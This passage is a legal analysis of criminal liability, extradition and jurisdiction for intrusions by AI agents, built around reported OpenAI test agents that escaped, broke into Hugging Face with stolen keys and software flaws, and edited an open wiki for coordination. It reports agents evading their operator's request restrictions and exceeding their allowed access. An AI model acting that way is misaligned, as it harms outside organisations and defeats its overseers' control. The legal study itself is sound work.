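An operator in OpenAI's position has a simple defence, because a hacking offence requires a person who meant to enter a system without right. OpenAI's staff meant the agents to break into software that the company had set up for that purpose, which is not a crime. The agents chose Hugging Face as a target themselves. One agent's reasoning included doubts about permission, but nobody can attribute those doubts to staff who had not read them.

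Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told AFP that courts have never had to deal with criminal intent in something that is not human and probably are not ready to (*When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?*, Asharq Al-Awsat). The article also quotes Gabriel Weil of the University of Houston, who said that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law treats an agent "very differently, at least for now".

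Company liability does not solve this problem. American law makes a company guilty of crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit. French law makes a company guilty of crimes that its organs or representatives commit on its behalf. Both rules attribute a human being's guilt to the company, and an AI agent cannot be guilty of a crime, so neither rule covers an intrusion for which no human is guilty.

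One reply is that OpenAI had two warnings: a team saw an agent on the internet in late May, and there was a security alert on 27 June. California's attorney general goes further in a civil suit filed on 16 November 2026. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of escape in the weeks before the attack, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents.

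These are allegations, and a criminal court would need the date of each incident, because an escape in August doesn't show what anyone knew in early July. The court would also need the content of the warnings, because an agent can reach the internet without breaking into anything.

American courts accept wilful blindness as a substitute for knowledge. Under the Supreme Court's definition in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The staff who handled the June alert might meet this test if they suspected that agents were attacking outsiders and chose not to look, but they would not if they misread the alert. Some American courts also combine what different employees knew and treat it as the company's knowledge, so they could consider the May observation together with the June alert. Combining knowledge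 in this way works better for offences that require only knowledge than for one that requires an intention to break in.

### Whether recklessness is enough

*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), by three lawyers at the American firm Ballard Spahr, argues that recklessness offers a way round the problem. It relies on a part of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act that punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". Almost any computer connected to the internet is protected. The lawyers think a company could be disregarding a known risk if it switches off a capable model's safeguards, sets it to exploit software flaws and leaves it even a restricted connection to the outside.

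The facts fit the word "reckless" quite well, but the same provision also requires intentional access, just as the British offences require knowledge that the act is unauthorised. Cohen and colleagues show that OpenAI may have been reckless about harm, but that matters only if a prosecutor can first prove that someone intended the access.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that a criminal case would succeed. He told AFP that the company or individual "would have to be at least reckless", which he explained as being substantially certain that the crime would occur and going ahead anyway. American criminal law usually defines recklessness less strictly, as consciously disregarding a serious risk, and substantial certainty is closer to knowledge. A prosecutor would have a lot to prove under either definition, and Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny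 questions of legal accountability*, reports that other legal experts also expect an extremely high burden.

Jack Nelson, deputy general counsel at the software company Ivanti, compared the companies to a tiger owner who puts no lock on the cage. The owner did not want the tiger to hurt anyone but knew that it could. The comparison is a good argument for making the companies pay damages but a weaker one for charging them with hacking. A court would convict such an owner, if at all, of keeping the animal carelessly, and the hacking laws in the table have no matching offence for AI agents.

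Future defendants may find it harder to claim that they could not have foreseen an intrusion. Calo expects that it "shouldn't be so hard" to prove foreseeability now that such incidents have happened. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about an organisation's duty of care in *Law at the Speed of AI*. They argue that published incidents put this kind of harm within what a deployer knows or ought to know, even if nobody could have predicted the agent's exact steps. "Ought to know" is a negligence standard, which supports a civil claim but not a conviction for intentional access. In Germany, though, the publicity could also matter in a criminal case. Conditional intent has two elements, and one is that the operator recognised the possibility of the intrusion. The more often agents escape, the less believable it becomes that an operator never considered it.

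### The Morris worm

The closest precedent is the case of Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University. In November 1988 he released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. Morris wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in network security and had tried to keep the worm from slowing machines down. But it copied itself far faster than he planned, and computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres crashed or stopped responding. A jury convicted him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and a federal appeals court upheld the conviction in 1991.

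Morris's lawyers argued that the government had to prove he intended to cause the damage. The court held that "intentionally", in the statute as it then stood, applied to the access and not to the damage. Morris received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of just over $10,000.

Cohen and colleagues cite the case because the worm spread without further direction from its author. They pair it with a 2021 ruling that let a claim proceed against Porsche over a remote software update that had allegedly damaged a car by accident. Both decisions reject the idea that a person is innocent because a program did the work or because the harm was a mistake.

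But Morris built the worm to enter strangers' computers, by guessing passwords and exploiting flaws, and Porsche meant to reach the car. Both intended the access and misjudged the consequences. OpenAI's staff can say they never intended the access. The precedent would fit better if someone had released an agent to break into one outside company and it had then broken into fifty.

### Permission

Access is "without right" only if the person entitled to control the system has not allowed it. The operator's instructions to the agent do not settle this. The agents disobeyed OpenAI when they first posted on DseWiki, but any visitor could edit the wiki, so their access was probably not "without right".

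An agent may also have permission to use a computer but go beyond it, as when a supplier gives a customer's agent a login for reading price lists and the agent finds a way to change the prices. The British Act covers this most directly, because the test is whether the owner consented to access "of the kind in question". The House of Lords applied that wording in 1999, when the United States sought to extradite a man named Allison from England. An American Express employee in Florida, who was allowed to open certain customer accounts, had opened others and passed the details on. The Lords held that permission for some accounts did not extend to others of the same type. By the same reasoning, permission to read the price lists would not extend to changing them. American law also covers a person who has permission to use a computer but alters information they are not entitled to alter, although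 the main offence also requires the person to obtain information. In France, a separate article punishes anyone who fraudulently adds or changes data.

Section 202a of German law applies only if the offender overcame special protection, so it does not cover access to an open wiki. A badly kept password still counts as protection. In 2024 a court in Jülich fined a programmer 3,000 euros for opening a company's database with a password found in readable form inside the company's own software. The ruling increases the legal risk for anyone whose agents use access keys that people have left exposed online, as OpenAI's did in May. The prosecutor would still have to show that a human intended the access.

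Permission can also be withdrawn. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an American appeals court held a company liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook after receiving a letter telling it to stop. DseWiki's moderator deleted pages, which is a much vaguer signal. No published account shows that anyone at OpenAI saw the deletions at the time.

### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

The leading American case on agents and permission is Amazon's suit against Perplexity, an AI company whose web browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can find and buy goods. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant out of its shop, but Perplexity continued and did not label the assistant's visits in a way that would have let Amazon block them. Amazon sued in November 2025, and in March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until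 trial.

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*. The judges considered only whether Perplexity had "accessed" Amazon's computers. They reasoned that the statute punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person, and that the assistant is a tool. The browser runs on the customer's own machine. It sends pictures of the screen to Perplexity and receives instructions back, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. On those facts, it was the customer who accessed Amazon's computers.

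The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which a court reads an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's reading could turn ordinary customers who use the assistant into criminals. They limited the ruling to the facts before them and left open whether a company might control an agent closely enough to count as the one gaining entry.

Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September, the appeals court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to block Perplexity (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case has returned to the San Francisco judge without a final decision. Alston & Bird's advisory, which treated the original injunction as encouraging, came out five days before the appeals court set the injunction aside.

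The judges did not decide whether Amazon could forbid an agent that a customer had let in. Orin Kerr, a law professor who specialises in computer crime, had suggested a test for that question before the ruling, in *AI Agents and the CFAA* (2026). He thinks that someone using another person's login is authorised only while acting as that person's agent, much as a neighbour with a house key may come in to feed the pets. This test would allow in a shopping assistant doing its customer's errand, but not an agent using a stolen password.

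For an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, the ruling helps both sides. Prosecutors can argue that if the agent is a tool, someone must be using it, and that no customer stood between OpenAI and the agent. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reflects the prosecutors' side in its subtitle, "Your AI Agent Can’t Violate Hacking Law. But You Might". Defence lawyers can point to the rule of lenity and to the judges' reluctance to stretch a 1980s statute. For the intrusion to be a crime, whoever gained access must also have done so intentionally, which the judges did not need to discuss.

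### The June 2026 order and the state of enforcement

On 2 June 2026, five weeks before the Hugging Face attack, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In section 4, he told the Attorney General to "prioritize the enforcement" of the hacking statute and the laws on identity fraud and wire fraud against anyone who uses AI to enter or damage a computer illegally. The section specifically mentions "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data" that someone then uses for a criminal or unlawful purpose.

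A president cannot create a crime by executive order, and this order applies to people who already broke the law by using AI. It makes an investigation more likely when an intrusion is deliberate, but an accidental intrusion still lacks the intention the crime requires. Cohen and colleagues therefore overstate the order's effect when they write that companies may now face exposure that did not exist a few months earlier.

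No criminal charge against OpenAI or Anthropic over the test incidents had become public by early December 2026. Hugging Face reported the break-in to the police, but its chief executive later said that the company would not take legal action for the time being. The known official steps in the United States are mostly civil or political:

- Fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI in August to preserve its records, according to Stan (2026), in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*.
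- Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, a legal demand for documents, under consumer protection law, as Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*, reports.
- A Senate investigation involving Senator Josh Hawley followed in September, according to Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*.
- Delaware's Department of Justice, which had approved OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, served its own subpoena, as Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, reported in November.
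- California sued for unfair business practices and public nuisance, and asks for 2,500 dollars per violation from each defendant.

The investigators could still pass their findings to criminal prosecutors. Police inquiries are often secret, so police may be investigating even if no charge is public. American lawmakers are debating whether to use the hacking statute, the Federal Trade Commission's powers or a new law, according to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026).

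### A dual-criminality check

Suppose one of the four cloud regions from which OpenAI's agents took passwords turns out to be in Frankfurt. German prosecutors are investigating a manager in San Francisco, whom they want the United States to extradite. The manager saw the June alert, thought that agents might well get into strangers' computers, and accepted this to keep the test on schedule. This manager is invented, and no published evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI reasoned this way.

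They begin by describing what happened without legal labels. Regis explains that under Article 25 of the Budapest Convention, the two states can name or categorise the offence differently as long as the underlying conduct is a crime in both. The convention applies that test to requests for evidence, and extradition treaties commonly use a similar one. An American judge would then ask whether the same conduct would be a crime under American law. The agents entered computers without permission and obtained information, so those elements match. The penalty may be a problem, because extradition treaties usually require a possible sentence of more than a year. The basic American offence carries at most one year, but the maximum rises to five if, for example, the information was worth more than 5,000 dollars.

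The judge could refuse the request over the manager's state of mind. A German court could find conditional intent, because the manager saw the danger and accepted it. When Congress wrote "intentionally" into the American hacking statute in 1986, the Senate committee explained that the access must be the person's "conscious objective". Accepting a risk falls short of that, so the manager's conduct may be a crime in Germany but only carelessness under American law.

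The German prosecutors would do better with evidence that satisfies both laws, such as a message showing the manager knew agents were already inside another company's server and told colleagues to leave them running. The operator's internal messages would help them more than additional server logs. If they need evidence from the United States rather than the manager's extradition, the dual criminality check may be looser, because the convention allows states to require it but does not oblige them to.

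If the manager were in Paris, Germany could use a European Arrest Warrant. Regis notes that for listed offences, including cybercrime, this largely removes the check that the act is a crime in both countries, provided the maximum sentence in the issuing state is at least three years. Section 202a, with a maximum of three years, just qualifies.

If the roles are reversed, with the operator in Frankfurt and the server in Virginia, American prosecutors who can prove a conscious objective will easily satisfy the German rule on intent, which requires less. They would also have to show that the data had special protection and that the agent overcame it. The Hugging Face intrusion meets this test because the agents used stolen keys and software flaws. A request over edits to an open wiki like DseWiki would fail, at least under section 202a.

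## Finding which countries may prosecute, and choosing between them

Suppose a prosecutor can show that a person in Warsaw deliberately sent an agent into a server in Vienna. Polish and Austrian law both punish that. Each country also has rules on which acts count as happening inside its borders and when its criminal law applies outside them. Article 22 of the Budapest Convention sets a minimum that these rules must meet in the 82 countries that have joined.

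### Article 22 of the Budapest Convention

Paragraph 1 covers all the convention's offences, which include damaging data and computer fraud as well as illegal access. It requires each party to have jurisdiction when someone commits one of them:

- in its territory;
- on board a ship flying its flag;
- on board an aircraft registered under its laws;
- abroad, if the offender is one of its nationals and the act is also a crime where it took place, or took place outside every state's territory.

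Most cases depend on the first ground, which the treaty does not define. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report*, the official commentary on the convention, gives two examples. A state has territorial jurisdiction if the attacker and the attacked computer are both inside its borders, and also if only the computer is. Austria must therefore be able to prosecute the intrusion into the Vienna server even if the operator has never entered the country. Neither example covers an attack launched from inside the state on a computer abroad. A passage on satellites suggests that this counts too, because it assumes that a state has jurisdiction if a transmission begins or ends in its territory.

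The grounds for jurisdiction over ships and aircraft matter when an offence happens outside every country's territory. If an agent breaks into the navigation computer of a tanker on the high seas, the flag state may be the only country that can treat the offence much like one committed on its own territory. The judges in the *Lotus* case treated the Turkish collier much like Turkish territory.

Nationality lets a state prosecute its own citizens for crimes they commit abroad. If a Spanish consultant in Morocco uses an agent to steal files from a Moroccan bank, Spain must be able to prosecute, because Morocco also punishes hacking. Paragraph 2 allows a party to opt out, wholly or in part, of this ground and the ones for ships and aircraft, but not of the ground for territory.

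The United States used the option. *Senate Treaty Document 108-11* (2003), in which President Bush asked the Senate to approve the convention, proposed a reservation because American law does not cover everything citizens do abroad. American prosecutors can still act when a citizen's offence affects particular federal interests, but if an American student hacks into a school in Vienna, the case is mainly Austria's concern.

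Paragraph 3 deals with countries that refuse to extradite their own citizens. Germany's constitution, for example, generally forbids surrendering a German to a country outside the EU. If a German operator's agent breaks into an Ohio hospital's computers and Germany refuses extradition only because the suspect is German, Germany must have jurisdiction itself and must put the case before its own prosecutors if the United States asks. The prosecutors treat it like any comparable German case, so they can still decide that the evidence is too thin.

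Paragraph 4 allows every party to claim more jurisdiction than this minimum, for instance when the victim is one of its nationals. Under paragraph 5, parties with competing claims must consult one another "where appropriate".

### How EU and national laws apply the same grounds

The EU has stricter rules for its members. Article 12 of Directive 2013/40, the EU's law on attacks against information systems, requires each member state to have jurisdiction over an offence committed "in whole or in part" on its territory. This expressly includes cases where the offender was physically present there, wherever the target was, and cases where the target was there, wherever the offender was. A state must also be able to prosecute its nationals, at least if the act was a crime where they did it. A state that extends its jurisdiction further, for instance to offences committed for the benefit of a company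 established there, must inform the European Commission. The directive binds every member state except Denmark, so it covers Ireland, which signed the Budapest Convention but never ratified it.

American law can reach hackers abroad because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act protects any computer used in or affecting commerce between American states or with foreign countries. The leading case on foreign hackers is *United States v. Ivanov* (2001). Aleksey Ivanov, working from Chelyabinsk in Russia, broke into the computers of Online Information Bureau, a Connecticut company that processed online payments for shops. He obtained the passwords for full control of the system and demanded about $10,000 not to wreck it. FBI agents invited him to Seattle for an interview with a company they had made up, and arrested him there.

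The judge gave two separate reasons for rejecting Ivanov's argument that an American court could not try him for what he had done in Russia. Congress had meant the statutes to apply abroad, and Ivanov had intended and caused harmful effects in Connecticut. Although he gained access through "a complex process initiated and controlled from a remote location", the access happened where the computers were. An AI agent is a more complicated process than anything Ivanov used, and its operator may have much less control over it. That lack of control may be a defence on intent, but the access would still happen where the computers are.

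In October 2001, after the events in the case, Congress added computers outside the United States to the definition if their use affects American commerce or communications. An agent that breaks into a server in Frankfurt belonging to a supplier of American hospitals might fall under the statute even if nobody connected with the attack is American. Courts have not settled how large the effect must be.

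Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act, a prosecutor has to show at least one "significant link" with the part of the UK where the trial takes place. For the basic hacking offence, it is enough that the accused was there at the time or that the computer they meant to enter was there. Since 2015 the act has also covered British nationals abroad, if their conduct is a crime in the country where it took place.

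Germany applies its law if the offender acted in Germany, or if the result occurred there or the offender expected it to. Its law also covers acts committed abroad against a German, if they are crimes there, but most commentators take "German" here to mean a human being. In the constructed case of the Austrian server owned by a German company, the company would therefore probably not count as a German victim, which weakens Germany's claim based on the victim's nationality.

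France is at the other end of the range. It can prosecute if one element of an offence takes place on French soil, and since 2016 French law has treated many online offences as committed in France if they harm a resident or a company with its seat there. Under this rule, an intrusion into a server in Singapore counts as committed in France if it harms a French company that keeps its data on that server. The rule would help French prosecutors in the Hugging Face case only if the intrusion harmed a French company, and not just the American parent.

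### The UN Convention, and who has joined what

The UN Convention against Cybercrime also sets out its jurisdiction rules in Article 22. It requires states to cover offences committed in their own territory or on their ships and aircraft. They may also cover offences committed by their nationals or stateless residents, against their nationals, or against the state itself. By contrast, the Budapest Convention requires states to cover offences by their nationals, subject to reservations.

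Parties to the Budapest Convention could already claim jurisdiction based on the victim's nationality under paragraph 4, so naming that ground changes less than it seems to. But when a treaty expressly permits a claim, other parties will find it harder to object that it is excessive.

The Budapest Convention dates from November 2001 and has been in force since July 2004, according to Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime*. The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties as of 2 June 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, Australia, Brazil, Nigeria and every EU member except Ireland. New Zealand joined in 2025 and Papua New Guinea in 2026. Thirteen more states had been invited to join, including South Korea, Mexico, Malaysia and Kenya. China, Russia, India and Indonesia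 are the largest countries that are not parties.

All four have signed the UN Convention. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists China, Russia, the EU, Britain, Iran and North Korea among those that signed on the first day, 25 October 2025. Germany signed in June 2026, Canada in July and, according to the same database, Indonesia and India in late September. Japan and South Korea had not signed by then. According to Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, the United States has not signed either, and the Convention has 96 signatures but only three ratifications.

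The convention needs 40 ratifications to take effect. Only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam have ratified it so far, so prosecutors cannot rely on it yet and may not be able to for years. Even once it takes effect, its offences will differ from country to country. Azerbaijan, for example, has declared that it will punish illegal access only if the offender got past security measures and meant to obtain data or had some other dishonest or criminal purpose. An agent that accessed an unprotected server would break no Azerbaijani rule made under the treaty.

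### The claims over DseWiki

Cornelißen (2026), in *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen* (How OpenAI's agents took over a Graz wiki), traced DseWiki to a wiki-hosting service run by Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Graz, Austria. Most press reports called DseWiki a German website. Satter and Seetharaman reported in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that Leitner provides space and software for six of the affected wikis. Someone else runs DseWiki, and the reporters could not reach that person.

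That makes Austria, rather than Germany, the European country most likely to claim jurisdiction. However, Leitner may rent a machine abroad, and the owner's nationality has not been published. Leitner could quickly say whether the machine is abroad and would probably know the owner's nationality.

The agents' side of the connection is a little clearer. ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that about 98.5 per cent of nearly 17,000 agent edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI often uses. Azure has data centres in dozens of countries, but Microsoft publishes lists that match its network addresses to regions, so an investigator with the complete addresses could probably identify the region the edits came from.

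| Country | Link to the case | Ground | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI, the apparent operator, is based there | Act began there | Strong |
| Austria | The host lives there and the server may be there | Act took effect there | Strong if the server is in Austria, otherwise weak |
| Country of the server, if not Austria | The agents changed pages stored there | Act took effect there | Strong |
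| Home country of the wiki's owner | The owner had to clean up | Victim's nationality | Depends on that country's code, weak in many |
| Country of the Azure data centre | The edits came from machines there | Arguably, act began there | Weak |
| Germany | The wiki is in German | None | None, unless the owner, server or data centre turns out to be German |

Even where a country's law applies, someone must have broken it. Satter and Seetharaman describe the conduct as falling short of hacking. Austria punishes illegal access only if the offender overcomes a specific security measure, and DseWiki had none until Leitner put editing behind a password on 4 September 2026. The agents got round OpenAI's own restriction, which blocked the type of web request that normally sends data. The old wiki software accepted edits through the type that normally only fetches a page.

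A charge of interfering with data would fit the facts better than one of illegal access. Cornelißen counts nine times when lists of links replaced the wiki's front page, and about 4,584 pages that the agents created on a site that had gathered 2,640 since 2001. A prosecutor would still need to show that a human intended the interference.

Each further website adds claims to prosecute. Researchers working separately found between 10 and 23 more sites, including link-shortening services at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee and the University of Toronto. Canada has a territorial claim over the Toronto service if the university runs it on machines in Canada, and the two Polish owners' personal sites give Poland a claim. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes another episode, in which agents collected access keys that people had left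 exposed online and used them to pull data from an FBI website of crime statistics. The researchers stress that the agents got round limits on automated use and did not hack a private database. Whatever the offence, that episode is wholly American on the published facts, because the operator and the site's owner are both in the United States.

### Relay machines and rented data centres

The Council of Europe's convention defines a computer system as a device, or group of connected devices, that processes data automatically under a program. A home router fits this definition, so in the constructed case Brazil has a strong claim to jurisdiction over the intrusion into the hijacked router.

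It is doubtful whether Brazil can also prosecute the Austrian intrusion. According to the Council of Europe, the convention's drafters faced a similar question when they considered requiring each state to take jurisdiction over offences that passed through satellites on its register. They decided against it partly because a satellite may be a mere conduit, with no meaningful link between the offence and the country of registration. A router that only passes traffic along is in much the same position, although in this case the router itself was also broken into.

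The United States takes a broader view of traffic that crosses its networks. When Congress widened the definition of a protected computer in 2001, the Justice Department explained that hackers abroad often route attacks on foreign victims through American machines. It said the change would let American investigators use fast domestic procedures in such cases, and prosecute where appropriate. The main purpose was to help other countries, which seems a better use of jurisdiction based on transit than holding a trial in a country with no connection to the offender or the victim.

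A rented data centre is a weaker basis for jurisdiction than a hijacked router, because the operator has paid to be there and the machine's owner is not a victim. Under the British test, a rented server in London that runs an agent against a target in Austria provides no significant link, because the accused is not in Britain and the computer they mean to enter without permission is in Austria. Germany's Federal Court of Justice reached a similar result in 2014 in the case of a man who had put Nazi symbols on YouTube from the Czech Republic. It held that an offender acts where they are physically present. The EU directive also refers to the offender's physical presence in setting out the cases a state must cover.

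A court should be slow to accept that an offence happens partly in Ireland because the model runs there. The argument for this did not exist for older programs, because when a person types commands, a data centre only carries them out. A model running in Ireland may pick the target and choose the stolen password there. On that view, a good part of the offence happens in Ireland, and the directive's "in whole or in part" is wide enough to include it. But this treats the agent's choices as the offender's acts while placing them somewhere the offender is not. It would also make jurisdiction depend on which data centre had spare capacity at the time. Ireland's importance in such a case is more practical, since its police can seize the machine.

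### When the operator is a company

Offender nationality is easier to apply when the operator is a man from Budapest who lives in Poland than when it is a company such as OpenAI. The Budapest Convention requires parties to cover offences by their "nationals" but does not specify whether companies count. International courts usually treat a company as a national of the state where it is incorporated, but they developed that rule for disputes between governments, not for criminal trials.

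National laws differ on whether a company can be prosecuted as a national. The British provision on nationals abroad covers only individuals. Germany fines companies but does not convict them, so no company can be a criminal offender under German law, whatever its nationality. Some states will keep these differences under the UN system. Vietnam, for example, declared on ratifying that it will hold companies criminally liable only where its own criminal code already does, and that other cases may lead to civil or administrative liability.

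Jurisdiction based on nationality would often add nothing against a company, because the company acted from home and its home state already has a territorial claim. It matters more for employees. If a German engineer in San Francisco deliberately used an agent to break into a stranger's server, Germany could claim jurisdiction over the engineer, provided the act was also a crime in California. A large AI laboratory employs citizens of dozens of countries, so a single decision could give half a dozen governments claims over the employees who made it. These claims would often fail if the intrusion was accidental, because the act must be a crime where it took place and American law requires an intention to enter.

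The EU directive lets countries prosecute offences committed for the benefit of a company established there, which avoids the question of corporate nationality. If the Netherlands adopted this optional ground, it would cover a Dutch firm whose contractor in Serbia uses an agent to steal a rival's designs. The ground would be hard to apply to a runaway test, because the company gains nothing from one.

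### Thirty organisations in a dozen countries

Suppose that the Hungarian living in Poland from Sántha's example starts an agent that breaks into the computers of 30 organisations in twelve countries, none of them Poland, Hungary or Ireland. The model runs in Ireland. On the way, the agent hijacks three routers in three more countries. Five of the victims are subsidiaries whose parent companies are based in two further countries.

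There are two ways to count the claims. The first is to count states:

| Ground | States |
|---|---|
| An organisation's system was in the country | 12 |
| A hijacked router was in the country | 3 |
| The operator was in the country | 1 |
| The operator is a national | 1 |
| The model ran in the country (doubtful) | 1 |
| A victim's parent company has its seat there (doubtful) | 2 |
| Total | 20 |

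The agent broke into systems in fifteen of these states. Dozens more could claim jurisdiction based on the effects on customers, since a hacked airline or hotel chain has customers nearly everywhere.

The second way is to count offences, because a court tries particular acts. The agent committed 33 intrusions, including those into the routers. Poland and Hungary can each claim all 33, and the country where each system is located can claim the intrusion there. That makes 99 well-founded claims, without counting Ireland or the parent companies.

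Most real cases would give fewer states jurisdiction. The group that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 targeted about 30 organisations but broke into only a few. Neither the Budapest Convention nor the EU directive requires states to punish attempted illegal access, so some countries where the attempts failed may have no offence to prosecute. Of the 20 states in the invented case, only Poland can arrest the operator without asking another state.

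### Settling competing claims

Neither treaty ranks the countries' claims, and no rule of international law puts the victim's country ahead of the offender's or gives priority to the first country to open a case. The Budapest Convention requires the states to consult each other on the choice, but according to the Council of Europe's commentary, a state may delay or refuse talks if it thinks they would harm its investigation. The states may agree to hold one trial for everything or divide the suspects among themselves.

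Under the UN Convention, the duty to consult begins when a state learns that another is investigating the same conduct. A party that thinks another has breached the treaty could in principle take the dispute to arbitration and then to the International Court of Justice. All three states that have ratified the treaty have opted out of that route, so for now no party can use it.

The EU has gone further, with a 2009 framework decision that obliges the authorities of member states to contact each other when they have reason to think they are pursuing the same person for the same acts, and to try to agree on a way to avoid the duplication. If they fail, they can turn to Eurojust, the EU's agency in The Hague for cooperation between prosecutors, which can recommend a country but cannot impose one. Eurojust's guidelines, first published in 2003 and revised in 2016, start from a presumption that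 the trial should take place where most of the crime, or its most important part, happened, or where most of the loss fell. Prosecutors then weigh other factors, such as where the suspect is, where the evidence is and whether courts there will admit it, the interests of victims and witnesses, and how far each case has got. They should not pick a country because its sentences are higher.

The presumption gives no clear answer in the case of the 30 organisations. The loss is spread across twelve countries and may not be concentrated in any of them, and the agent worked partly in Ireland and partly on the victims' machines. The other factors favour Poland, because the operator lives there and the instructions that prove what the operator intended are probably on a laptop in the operator's home. The victims' countries would do best to send Poland their server logs and hold back their own charges.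 From February 2027 an EU regulation will provide a common procedure for transferring criminal cases between member states.

For the Hugging Face intrusion, the same factors favour prosecution in the United States, where the operator, its staff and its records are. Eurojust's guidelines do not bind American prosecutors, and if those prosecutors charge nobody, a European prosecutor has no American case to defer to.

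### The ban on trying someone twice

Inside the EU, a second trial for the same acts is unlawful in most cases. Under Article 54 of the Schengen Convention of 1990, once one participating state has finally decided a person's case, another cannot prosecute that person for "the same acts". If there was a sentence, the ban applies only if the person has served it or is serving it, or if it can no longer be enforced. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights contains the same ban.

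The EU's Court of Justice decides whether two prosecutions concern the same acts by looking at the facts, whatever each country calls the offence. In *Van Esbroeck* (2006), a Norwegian court had convicted a Belgian man of importing drugs, and Belgium then prosecuted him for exporting them. The court held that the acts are the same if they form a set of circumstances "inextricably linked together" in time, in space and by their subject matter. Exporting and importing one consignment would normally meet that test. Likewise, if Poland convicts an operator of sending an agent into a server in Vienna, Austria cannot try the operator again for the agent's arrival.

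The outcome is much less clear for intrusions that Poland left out of its charges. The defence would say that the operator gave one instruction and that everything the agent did that night was one event. Prosecutors in Italy, for example, would answer that an Italian hospital is a different victim on a different machine. They could cite *Kraaijenbrink* (2007), in which the court held that a shared criminal intention does not by itself turn separate acts into the same acts. The Italian prosecutors have the better argument if the agent attacked each organisation independently, and a weaker one if the agent used passwords stolen from the first victim to enter the second. Prosecutors in the countries involved therefore have a good reason to agree on a complete list of victims before the first trial begins.

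Closing a case can also block prosecution in other countries, but only after a real investigation, so a country cannot protect a local AI company by opening a case and quickly closing it. In *Kossowski* (2016), the court held that a Polish decision to drop a case did not stop Germany from prosecuting, because the Polish prosecutor had not carried out a detailed investigation or interviewed the victim or a key witness.

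Companies can rely on the ban too. Italy's competition authority fined Volkswagen five million euros in 2016 over its diesel emissions, and German prosecutors obtained a one-billion-euro fine in 2018. Volkswagen did not contest the German fine, which became final while the Italian one was still before the courts. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that the ban could bar the Italian fine if both concerned the same facts, even though Italy had acted first and neither country called its fine criminal. An AI company that had lost control of an agent might therefore prefer a quick settlement with one member state to a long dispute with several.

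Outside the Union, the protection mostly ends. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids a second trial, but the committee that monitors it interprets the ban as applying only within one country. American courts treat each government as a separate sovereign with its own right to punish, a doctrine the Supreme Court confirmed in *Gamble v. United States* (2019). An operator who has served a sentence in Poland could still be tried in New York for the same intrusion. The doctrine also allows a state to hold its own trial after a federal one, although some states, including California, forbid this. German courts can also try someone again after a conviction outside Europe, but they must deduct the sentence already served.

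In one hacking case, the European ban on trying someone twice did have an effect beyond Europe. A Slovenian court convicted a Serbian man of attacking a computer system, and he served his sentence. German police later arrested him at the request of the United States. In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that Germany could not extradite him for acts that the Slovenian judgment already covered. This protected him while he stayed in the EU, but American prosecutors could still have tried him for those acts if he had gone to the United States.

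### Protection against havens, or a source of conflict

The usual argument for letting many states claim jurisdiction over the same offence is that some of them will not prosecute. In May 2000 the ILOVEYOU worm spread by email to millions of computers worldwide, and investigators traced it to a student in Manila. The Philippines had no law against hacking at the time, so prosecutors had to drop the case. If only the offender's country could prosecute, hackers could avoid prosecution by living in a country without such a law.

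The same story shows the limits of the argument. Countries with victims had laws they could have applied, but the student was in the Philippines, where the lack of a matching offence blocked both prosecution and extradition. The Philippines closed that gap by passing a computer crime law and, later, joining the Budapest Convention. Claims by other countries are useful when the suspect travels, as Ivanov did.

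Overlapping claims can cause disputes between governments. After Ivanov's arrest, the FBI used his and a companion's passwords to copy data from computers in Chelyabinsk, and in 2002 Russia's security service opened a criminal case against an FBI agent for hacking. Each country could base its claim on a computer in its own territory. Overlapping claims can also harm defendants, since one person cannot realistically answer charges in twelve countries, and the threat of trial in several can push even an innocent defendant into a plea bargain.

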